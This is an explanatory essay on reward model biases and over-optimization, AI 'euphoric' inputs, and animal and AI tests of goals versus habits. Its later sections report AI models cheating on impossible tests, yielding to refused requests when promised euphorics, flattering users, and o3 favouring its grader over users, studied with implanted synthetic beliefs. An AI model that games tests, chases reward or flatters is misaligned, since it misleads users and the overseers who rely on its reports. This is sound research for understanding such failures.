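Real answers run to many sentences, which gives a reward model more features to overvalue. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models, including one that led a major benchmark. It found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence remained despite earlier attempts to fix them. It also found new biases, some towards the writing styles of particular language models and others related to the order of the answers.

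Researchers who test only for known biases will miss unknown ones. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest possible biases, test whether a reward model showed them, and refine the most promising suggestions over several rounds. This worked better than testing one large batch of guesses. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with unnecessary spaces or made-up content.

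Preferring longer answers and preferring extra spaces are different kinds of mistake. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so length is a reasonable proxy for usefulness within the usual range, just as a larger egg may produce a healthier chick. Extra spaces are never useful, so a preference for them looks more like an accident of training than an exaggeration of something good.

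Language models pick up these biases when they train on a reward model's choices. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Gemma 2 and Llama 3 both wrote longer answers with more bold text and more paragraph breaks after training on choices made by an uncorrected reward model.

### How over-optimization works

If a language model trains long enough against a flawed reward model, its answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models.

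They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold model's score rose at first and later fell.

They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. In best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

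KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let d be the square root of this divergence. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 raises it only to 3.2. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score in best-of-n sampling follows

R = d(a − b·d)

R is the improvement over the starting model, a is the initial improvement per unit of distance, and b is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.1.

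| Distance d | Initial benefit, a·d | Loss from errors, b·d² | True improvement, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

True quality peaks at a distance of 5. At 10 the answers are no better than before optimization, and beyond that they are worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted results well for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found R = d(a − b·ln d) fitted better.

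Random errors in the scores wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above average will then be 2 points better than average, and those that score 8 points above average will be 4 points better, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be distributed differently or that something else is also going wrong. One possibility is that the reward model's scores keep rising with length after extra length has stopped helping the reader.

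### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and extrapolated them further beyond the training examples. But correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only cause.

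*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects evidence that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the language model it trains. The evidence on language model size is thin, though, because Gao and colleagues compared only two.

The most useful addition concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimize if they have trained the reward model on M comparisons between answers. They proved that, under simplified assumptions, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

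√min(K, ln M)

K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and M is the number of comparisons. If K is below ln M, the developers stop before learning all they can from the comparisons, while going past ln M adds nothing and risks over-optimization. More comparisons therefore let developers optimize further, but the benefit grows slowly. Doubling the largest improvement requires making ln M four times as large, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

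Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. When the reward model's choices contained no noise, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best improvement, while a straight line explained about half. A curve based on ln M without the square root did nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the curve's exact shape. They chose among answers a language model had already written, and have not yet tested the rule on human choices or on models in training.

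### Euphorics

A reward model only gives scores, but a language model can also choose what to do. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety looked for inputs that language models prefer to everything else. They made models choose one experience from each of many pairs and used the choices to score every experience, much as Brown and Young rated the objects in their mazes. They then optimized new inputs, which they called "euphorics", to win these comparisons.

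Some euphorics are readable text. One that the team produced for the model Qwen 2.5 72B lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived tests, models chose text of this kind over saving a human life. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the models also preferred descriptions of such scenes to curing cancer.

Others are images that look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a baby. The team started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted every pixel to raise the model's preference score. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the research, reports that for a version of Qwen that can process images, the score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after some 75 steps, and levelled off near 4.5 in a search of 500 steps. When models ranked images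 together with 644 written descriptions, they placed euphoric images above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

The images also had effects that the team hadn't optimized for. Models' average self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their writing became more cheerful. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images weren't simply disrupting the network. The team also made inputs that models strongly disliked, but advises against expanding that work.

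In another experiment, a model repeatedly chose among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to attractive natural images, and the other two to unattractive ones. The model had to try each option once before choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, three versions of Qwen chose the euphoric option 61, 82 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

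This is better evidence of a supernormal preference than the beetles on beer bottles, because the models could have chosen an attractive natural stimulus instead. But the Center for AI Safety's term for the result, "drug-seeking behavior", overstates it. Someone who picks their favourite of four biscuits 82 per cent of the time isn't addicted to it. Addicts give up things they otherwise value, and the models gave up nothing by choosing the euphoric.

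Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that models were more likely to comply with requests they would normally refuse if they were promised more euphorics. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*, the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases below 5. This suggests that the promise had a weak influence compared with the models' safety training.

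### Exaggeration and adversarial noise

The text euphorics have much in common with supernormal stimuli. Each detail is pleasant by itself, and the texts contain far more of them than an ordinary description would. If each detail adds to the score, this is heterogeneous summation, which Ross-Smith found when she added features to a model gull's head. A reader can see what has been exaggerated, and could test its effect by removing the bread or the sunlight and asking the model to choose again.

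The images come from a different tradition, research on adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network makes a mistake. Much of their power comes from the number of values an image contains. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Ren and colleagues used, consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose a network calculates its score by multiplying each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that helps would raise the score by

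196,608 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 19.7

If each change were in a random direction, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but an optimizer can exploit them in the same way by calculating which direction to change each pixel. No single feature of the image has to become more prominent.

An image that is euphoric for one model has little or no effect on another, whereas giant eggs attract several species of bird. Even ordinary adversarial images often work on more than one network. The euphoric images therefore seem to depend on details of a particular model rather than on something any network would learn from pictures of pleasant things.

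The models' descriptions of kittens and babies complicate this account. The noise may activate the same internal features as a photograph of a kitten, only more strongly. The network's later layers would then process the image as an exaggerated kitten, even though people couldn't recognize it as one. Researchers could test this with a dummy experiment inside the network. They would find the features that respond to pleasant photographs, suppress them one at a time, and measure whether the preference for the noise disappears.

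Biologists have never been able to search for stimuli in this way, because they can't calculate how each point of light on a gull chick's retina affects its pecking. Tinbergen and Ross-Smith tested a few features they could think of, so their experiments couldn't have revealed a pattern of static that chicks find irresistible, even if one exists.

A reward model's preference for ever longer answers is a supernormal response in the full sense, because it extends a useful preference beyond the range where it was useful. The preference for text euphorics may be another. The images meet the minimal definition, since they are artificial and draw a stronger response than natural ones, but what is known about them fits adversarial noise better. A model's preference for these images is therefore poor evidence that it will pursue exaggerated versions of ordinary things.

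### Preferences, judgments and role-play

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that choices like these don't establish that models have anything like pleasure, even unconscious pleasure. A person can judge one disaster to be worse than another without feeling either, and a model that prefers a sunny afternoon might be making the same kind of judgment. It might also want the afternoon without enjoying it, or be playing a character who would enjoy it. When Ren and colleagues compared conversations, they asked which one had made the model "more happy / less sad". That question presupposes that the model can be happy, and may lead it to act as if it has feelings.

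Ren and colleagues' best reply is that they optimized only for the models' choices, yet the models' reported happiness and the tone of their writing changed too. That would be a strange coincidence if the choices were arbitrary, so the measures probably have a common cause. But that cause could be role-play, since a model playing a delighted character would also choose, report and write in keeping with the role.

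Experiments that change a model's internal activity give stronger evidence that its preferences affect its behaviour. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activity that tracked how much it preferred different tasks. When they added activity in that direction, the model chose tasks it would otherwise have passed over. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), which surveys this research, finds that behaviour changes whenever researchers edit a representation of this kind. These results make it hard to dismiss a model's stated preferences as unrelated to what it does.

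The evidence has gaps. The model's ordinary choices hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues removed the direction they had found, so that direction can be only part of what produces those choices. Adding it had no effect in a larger model. The preferences also changed with the character the model was playing. Williams points out that Anthropic researchers similarly found that a model uses the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters. Both results fit well with the idea that the model is role-playing.

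Williams also objects that Ren and colleagues gave models a way to end a conversation they disliked but no way to get more of one they liked. The four-option test partly answers this objection, since a model could get more euphoric images by choosing the right option. But it doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a model might have assumed that its task was to find the best option and keep choosing it.

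The comparison with animals doesn't depend much on whether a model feels anything. Tinbergen could count a chick's pecks without knowing whether the chick enjoyed them. It matters more whether the model has a drive or only makes a judgment, because a model that merely rates an image highly has no reason to seek out another. A preference expressed in role-play is less reassuring than a mere judgment, since a character's preferences can still guide real actions.

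### Responding to an input and seeking it out

A reward model only takes in text and returns a number, so it can't seek out exaggerated inputs. The training process searches for them, much as candy companies search for products that appeal to buyers. Exaggeration therefore requires only a detector that responds too strongly and a process that keeps trying new inputs, not an agent that wants it. GPT-4o's flattery could have arisen this way without the model desiring approval.

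The researchers did most of the searching for euphorics. They had access to the networks' internal calculations, and they made each model try all four options before it could choose. The models then learned which option led to the images and returned to it, which goes beyond what the gull chicks did. But this doesn't show that a model would look for stronger euphorics or ones nobody had shown it. The experiment also hardly tests Turner's prediction that an agent with foresight would avoid such inputs, because the euphorics didn't interfere with anything else the models were trying to do.

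*AI emotions and aligned behavior* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the two did conflict. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make programs pass contradictory tests "by any means necessary", which it could do only by cheating. It cheated in 83 of 100 attempts. When the prompt promised it text like the sunlit afternoon if it didn't cheat, it cheated in 99. The experimenter suspects that mentioning cheating suggested the idea, but cheating fell to 67 per cent with another prompt that also mentioned it and warned that some tests might be impossible.

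The offer failed as a bribe, but DeepSeek might still respond to a euphoric optimized for it, since Ren and colleagues had optimized this one for a Qwen model. A better test would offer a model a euphoric optimized for that model in exchange for concessions of varying size, such as a wrong answer on a task it normally tries to get right, and compare that with an offer of an ordinary pleasant text.

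### Whether retraining removes the effect

Retraining can weaken a known bias considerably. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports on reward models that favoured long, vague and jargon-filled answers. The researchers trained them further on counterfactual examples, which change one such feature at a time, much as Tinbergen's dummies did.

| Feature | Preference before | Preference after | People's preference |
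|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |

This removed about nine tenths of the excess preference for jargon but only a little over half of the excess for length. Scores on a general benchmark fell by only about 0.9 per cent. The result fits the prediction from animal learning that examples with too much of a feature, as well as too little, should bring a preference back towards the natural level.

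Developers may not need to retrain the whole network. *BiasReducer* (2026) presents a method that changes only the final step, in which a reward model turns its internal activity into a score. Across five reward models, the method raised performance on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, and did better than two methods that retrain. Both approaches start from features that a person or program has identified. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) needs no list of suspected features because it uses the reward model itself to search for answers it scores wrongly.

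*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model redirects optimization pressure towards the remaining biases. Developers therefore need to optimize a model against the corrected reward model and inspect its answers, because a test for the old bias won't show whether training now exploits another.

Euphoric images need an even stricter test because they work on one particular network. Modest retraining might make the old images useless while leaving the model just as vulnerable to new ones. To check whether the weakness is gone, researchers would have to repeat the whole search on the retrained model and see whether the best new image still beats every natural one. Experience with jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safety training, gives some reason to doubt that retraining would remove the weakness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites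 evidence that larger models learn more efficiently from examples of attacks, but that attacks improve with scale faster than this kind of training does.

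## How experiments on animals tell goals from habits

A model that keeps choosing the option that leads to a euphoric image may want the image, or it may have a habit of choosing that option. Psychologists have the same problem with rats. When a hungry rat presses a lever for food, it may be working for the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press, and the behavior would look the same either way.

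*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) restates two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues used to tell goal-directed actions from habits. An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the animal knows about the action's result and on how much the animal wants that result now. A habit depends on neither, and a stimulus triggers it because reward followed the same response in the past.

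### Making the food worthless

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported outcome devaluation, which became the standard test. The experimenter trains an animal to earn a reward, makes the reward worthless, and checks whether the animal works less for it before learning anything new about the action.

Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The rats earned 50 pellets at one per press, then 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses (Nelson, 2006, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*). One group then received pellets paired with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, while another received the pellets and the injections at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on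 the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When both groups returned to the lever, which now produced nothing, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

The test works only because the lever produces no pellets. If pellets still arrived, each unpleasant mouthful could teach the rat to stop pressing, even if pressing was a habit. These rats had never received a pellet they disliked after pressing the lever. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were now bad.

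Illness might also have made the rats less active in general. To check this, Adams and Dickinson gave rats a second food that arrived regardless of what they did. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food.

### What extended training does

In 1982 Adams tested whether practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. Rats pressed a lever for pellets, one per press, until some had earned 100 and others 500. He then made half of each group ill after they ate pellets. When the lever produced nothing, the rats that had been made ill pressed less than the others in the 100-pellet group, but not in the 500-pellet group. When the lever produced pellets again, the rats that had been made ill pressed less in both groups. The heavily trained rats therefore did dislike the pellets, but their dislike hadn't affected their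 pressing until the pellets arrived.

Adams's other experiments suggest that repeating an action is not all that makes it a habit. In one, some rats earned only 100 pellets but were given enough free ones, over nine sessions with the lever out of reach, to match the total eaten by rats that had earned 500. They too kept pressing for pellets that had made them ill, so experience with the food accounted for at least part of the effect that Adams might have attributed to practice. In another experiment, rats trained over two days still responded to devaluation, while rats that earned the same number of rewards over ten days did not.

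How an action earns food also affects whether it becomes a habit. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so extra presses earn little. Dickinson and two colleagues found in 1983 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats trained on ratio schedules but not in rats trained on interval schedules. This held when they matched the groups on either the share of presses that earned food or the rate at which food came.

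Other researchers have trained rats extensively without producing habits. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla taught rats several actions and used more than one food. In 1985 they found that devaluation affected a heavily trained action as much as a moderately trained one, and in 1988 that it affected the heavily trained action more. Dickinson proposes that a rat with several actions and foods keeps noticing which action earns which food. Extended training therefore produces habits in rats most reliably when there is one action and one food.

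Devaluation tests both criteria together. Another test, contingency degradation, focuses on what the animal knows about its action. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which rats earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then delivered free sugar solution, but pressing one lever delayed it. The rats that had earned 120 pellets learned to press that lever less, while those that had earned 360 pressed both levers equally.

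### Finding out that the food has gone bad

A rat that keeps working for food that made it ill may not be acting from habit. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar solution in a single session and made them ill straight afterwards. When the rats next had the lever, they pressed it as much as rats that had become ill hours after the session. Those that had tasted the sugar again in the meantime pressed less. One session is very little training for a habit, and Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the rats that kept pressing still wanted the sugar because they had not yet tasted it again and found it unpleasant.

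Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without this second taste. But Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to push open a panel to reach the sugar after pressing the lever, and Rescorla's rats didn't. Balleine and colleagues therefore trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but didn't change the second.

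The same rat could therefore seem to act out of habit at the start of the sequence and toward a goal at the end. Balleine and colleagues think cues associated with the food directly trigger the action closest to it, while earlier actions depend on how much the rat values the food, which it has to learn by tasting it. Before experimenters call an action a habit, they need to give the animal a chance to discover that it no longer wants the result.

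### Planned values and stored values

Reinforcement learning offers a way to make the distinction precise. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, contrasts systems that use a model of the world to work out what an action will lead to with systems that store a value for each action. In the simplest case, a planner calculates

V(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a produces outcome o, and U(o) is the outcome's current value. If pressing the lever always produces a pellet worth 1, pressing is worth 1. Once the rat knows that pellets are worth 0, the value of pressing drops to 0 before the rat touches the lever again.

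A habit stores a single number, Q, and adjusts it after each press:

Q ← Q + 0.1 · (r − Q)

Here r is the reward from the latest press. Q summarizes past rewards but doesn't record what they were, so spoiling the pellets can't change Q until the rat presses again. In the table, both systems start at 1 before devaluation, and a sickening pellet counts as a reward of −1.

| Presses since devaluation | Planned value | Stored value, no pellets | Stored value, sickening pellets |
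|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.76 |

After ten presses that produce nothing, the stored value is still about 0.35. It would be the same for a rat that still liked pellets, so experimenters compare the two groups instead of only watching whether a rat keeps pressing. When sickening pellets arrive, the stored value falls much faster. *Stimulus control of habits* reports this pattern in rats. Devaluation did not affect their pressing while the levers produced nothing, but reduced it once pellets came.

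An animal can pass the devaluation test without planning step by step. Jensen describes an intermediate method, the successor representation, in which the animal stores how often it expects to visit each place in future and multiplies those figures by what each place is worth now. If the food in one corner of a maze goes bad, the animal can immediately lower the value of heading there without imagining the route. But if someone blocks a corridor, the stored expectations are wrong until the animal learns new ones. Jensen cites an experiment in which people adapted more readily to changed rewards than to changed routes, as we would expect if they used this method.

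Full planning also takes a lot of computation. An animal with four possible moves at each step has about a million possible sequences of ten moves. If it looks only three moves ahead and relies on stored values for the rest, it has to consider only 64. Some researchers think people plan this way, so one decision can draw on both a plan and a habit.

### Two systems in one animal

Experiments on the brain suggest that extended training doesn't erase what a rat knows about the lever. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their pressing, then temporarily shut down part of the frontal cortex called the infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They had no chance to relearn what the lever did, so the knowledge must have survived while the habit controlled their behaviour.

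Damage to other areas can disable either kind of control. In 2004 Yin and colleagues trained rats long enough to produce a habit, but those with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still pressed less for food that had made them ill. In later experiments, damage to the inner part made pressing insensitive to devaluation. A normal rat has both systems, and its behaviour depends on which has more influence at the time.

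This makes a failed devaluation test ambiguous. Suppose a rat's tendency to press is

w · V + (1 − w) · Q

where w is the influence of planning. Just after devaluation V is 0 and Q is still 1, so the tendency is 0.3 if w is 0.7, and 0.7 if w is 0.3. The test can show that w is low, but not whether the habit has grown stronger or planning has become weaker. De Wit and colleagues raise this problem for research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients keep responding for devalued outcomes more than other people do, which looks like an excess of habit. But in one study their errors were related to how well they knew which response produced which outcome, and not to how well they knew which response went with which stimulus. That fits weak goal-directed control better than strong habits.

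### Practice and habit in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that people form habits the way Adams's rats did. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments with 304 people.

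| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earn points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

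In the shock experiment, volunteers pressed a pedal when a signal warned of a shock to one wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on that wrist. Responses to its signal fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the wrist that was still connected, and longer training made no significant difference. None of the other experiments showed a reliable effect of longer training. The statistical evidence against an effect was moderate in the last three experiments and weak in the shock experiment. In the noise experiment, the evidence weakly favoured an effect, but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least.

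Two later groups also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result but drew a different conclusion. Most of their volunteers kept pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of, even after one day of training, so both groups suggested that the task creates habits almost at once. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these volunteers still wanted the snack, perhaps to save for later.

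To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. The share was 56 per cent among students trained for one day and 77 per cent among those trained for three, so practice seemed to make people more flexible. The students who adapted least also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant. That correlation was modest (0.32), and it was weaker in the two earlier datasets (0.20 and 0.28), so lingering desire probably explains some of the apparent habits but not all.

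Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that the contingency test doesn't reveal habits in people either. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game, played in daily life, in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were still more likely to remain goal-directed, despite receiving more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour of training, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another.

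People may form habits in these experiments but override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to studies in which the same people responded out of habit when they had to answer very quickly and followed their goals when they had more time. Two competing systems would produce this pattern if the habitual response were ready sooner. A person, or any system with both kinds of control, can therefore pass the test when given time to think but fail it when rushed.

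However, the equation for Q may not describe human habits well. De Wit and colleagues cite studies that used a separate task to estimate how much people relied on planning and how much on stored values. Reliance on planning predicted who would respond to devaluation, but reliance on stored values did not.

### Where planning pays

Planning takes time, so it is worthwhile only when it leads to better choices than habit does. Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver tested when this happens in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments* (2020). They simulated an animal trying to reach a refuge while a predator hunted it, and compared animals that imagined possible future moves with animals that relied on habit.

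When the simulated animals could see only a short way, as in water, planning gave little advantage. On land, where they could see further, planning helped most in landscapes like savanna, where open ground alternates with patches of cover. An animal there can often see the predator in time to choose between several routes, and can hide behind the cover. In open country there is nowhere to hide, and in dense vegetation the animal rarely sees the predator early enough for a plan to help.

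Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move from water to land favoured planning in vertebrates. Their simulations show where planning would have been useful, but are weaker evidence of when it evolved. They also help explain why planning hasn't replaced habits, since an animal that crosses different kinds of terrain can gain from having both.

Some insects solve problems flexibly. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Loukola, Perry and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar solution. They then glued down the nearer two of three balls, so that a trained bee had to fetch the furthest one while other bees watched. When the watching bees were tested with all three balls loose, most rolled the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the ball they had seen used.

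These bees were more flexible than the digger wasps that kept going back to inspect their burrows, and they weren't copying a fixed series of movements. Their choice suggests that they had learned what a ball at the centre would bring, which is Dickinson's criterion of knowledge. But a bee might do the same if it were drawn to the centre and moved whatever ball it met on the way. The experiment also didn't test the criterion of desire, because the sugar never lost its value. Researchers could test this by making the sugar unpleasant to the bees in a separate setting, then seeing whether they still rolled the ball when doing so brought no sugar.

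## Whether trained agents act on goals or habits

Dickinson's two criteria, knowledge of an action's result and desire for it, also apply to trained agents. These agents are in some ways easier to test than bees or rats, because researchers can record and change the activity of every unit in a network, and can copy the network and teach each copy something different.

Many agents learn through model-free training, a form of reinforcement learning that gives the network no separate model of the world for trying out moves. This training can produce habits that store a single value for each action, but a large network could also learn to plan if planning earned more reward. Two teams have looked for signs that this happens.

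### Foraging agents

For *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, get enough sleep and avoid predators. Cows appear in scattered patches and run out as the agent eats them, so it has to leave each patch and come back later. The reward at each step is

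R = 0.1 × (1 + s_health + s_food + s_drink + s_energy)

Each s is 1 if the agent has more than about half the maximum of that resource, and −1 if it has less. An agent with plenty of everything earns 0.5 per step, and one that is short only of food earns 0.3. The formula gives no reward for exploring, remembering or planning.

The agents mostly stayed near their starting point until about 20,000 rounds into training, when they abruptly began to travel much farther. The researchers then froze the weights and put the agents in new landscapes, where they could find their way back to food only by using the network's short-term memory. The agents first made loops from the starting point in one direction after another, much as ants and bees do in unfamiliar surroundings. Once they had covered most of the area, they usually went straight from one known patch to another.

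Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyzed which patch an agent chose 50 steps before each meal. Agents preferred patches they had visited more recently, and where they had seen more cows and eaten less. They avoided patches where they had met predators. Agents without memory did much worse at the task. The choices therefore depended on what an agent had learned about each patch, so they were much more than a fixed response to the sight of food.

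It is harder to show that the agents planned their routes. In a later account with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that an agent heading for food could be planning, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple rule, and that behaviour alone can hardly show which.

They therefore borrowed a technique from neuroscience, where researchers estimate a rat's position from the activity of its brain cells. They fitted a linear formula to estimate an agent's position from the activity of the network's 512 memory units, then tested it on a later part of the same episode. The formula predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline that used only the agent's average movement.

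This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. You can estimate where a train will be in ten minutes from its position and direction, even though the train has no plan. The network might likewise contain only the agent's current position and direction, which would be enough to predict its future position fairly well because the agent usually moves in similar patterns.

The result also depended on an extra training task in which the network had to report its position relative to the starting point. Without this task, the formula did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large landscapes though not in small ones. Keeping track of position evidently helps an agent find its way, but an agent can keep track of its position without comparing possible routes. A stronger test would be to change the supposed plan inside the network and see whether the agent took a different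 route, but the ForageWorld study did not include this test.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush and Chung's team ran a test of that kind on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had model-free training and no built-in planner.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes, simple detectors that read a particular piece of information from a network's activity, to look for concepts useful for planning. They then studied how plans formed inside the network. When they altered the network's activity to change the plans, the agent's behaviour changed too. The plans therefore helped to produce the agent's moves and were not just predictions of them.

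The plans emerged in training at the same time as the ability to use extra computing time. This also suggests planning, because a stored response is ready immediately and doesn't improve if the agent waits. Extra time had a similar effect on the people who responded out of habit when rushed but followed their goals when they had longer.

Bush and colleagues found that the network's method strongly resembled a parallel version of bidirectional search, which works forward from the present situation and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. With four possible moves at each step, a single search of ten moves covers about a million sequences, while two searches of five moves each cover 2 × 4^5 = 2,048, though the planner also has to check where they meet.

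The Sokoban network meets Dickinson's criterion of knowledge, at least within a puzzle. The experiment didn't test the criterion of desire, because the aim was always to put boxes on marked squares. An agent can plan skilfully towards an aim that it would keep even if the result became worthless. Researchers could test for this by making one kind of target worthless, but a network that sees only the puzzle has no obvious way to learn that the target's value has changed, whereas a language model can learn this from text.

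### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Telling a language model in a prompt what its grader rewards is a poor test of whether it seeks reward, because the model may not believe the claim or may realize it is being tested. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model that had to choose between users and a grader sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided increasingly with its grader during reinforcement learning. They also changed the model's beliefs through further training. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company style guides, that treated an invented fact as true. In one set, the invented fact is that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python programs that use double quotation marks. They then trained the model under study to predict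 this text. The documents mention only what someone rewards or prefers and never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

A single belief isn't enough for this test, because a model that learns that graders like double quotation marks may suppose that users like them too, and use them to please users. This kind of inference happened in early experiments, where one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law.

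The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while a second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how they behave:

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂

Here rate₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks, and rate₂ is how often the second does. If the rates are 70 and 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the leadership instead, the gap would be negative. If the model had a fixed habit of using double quotation marks, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

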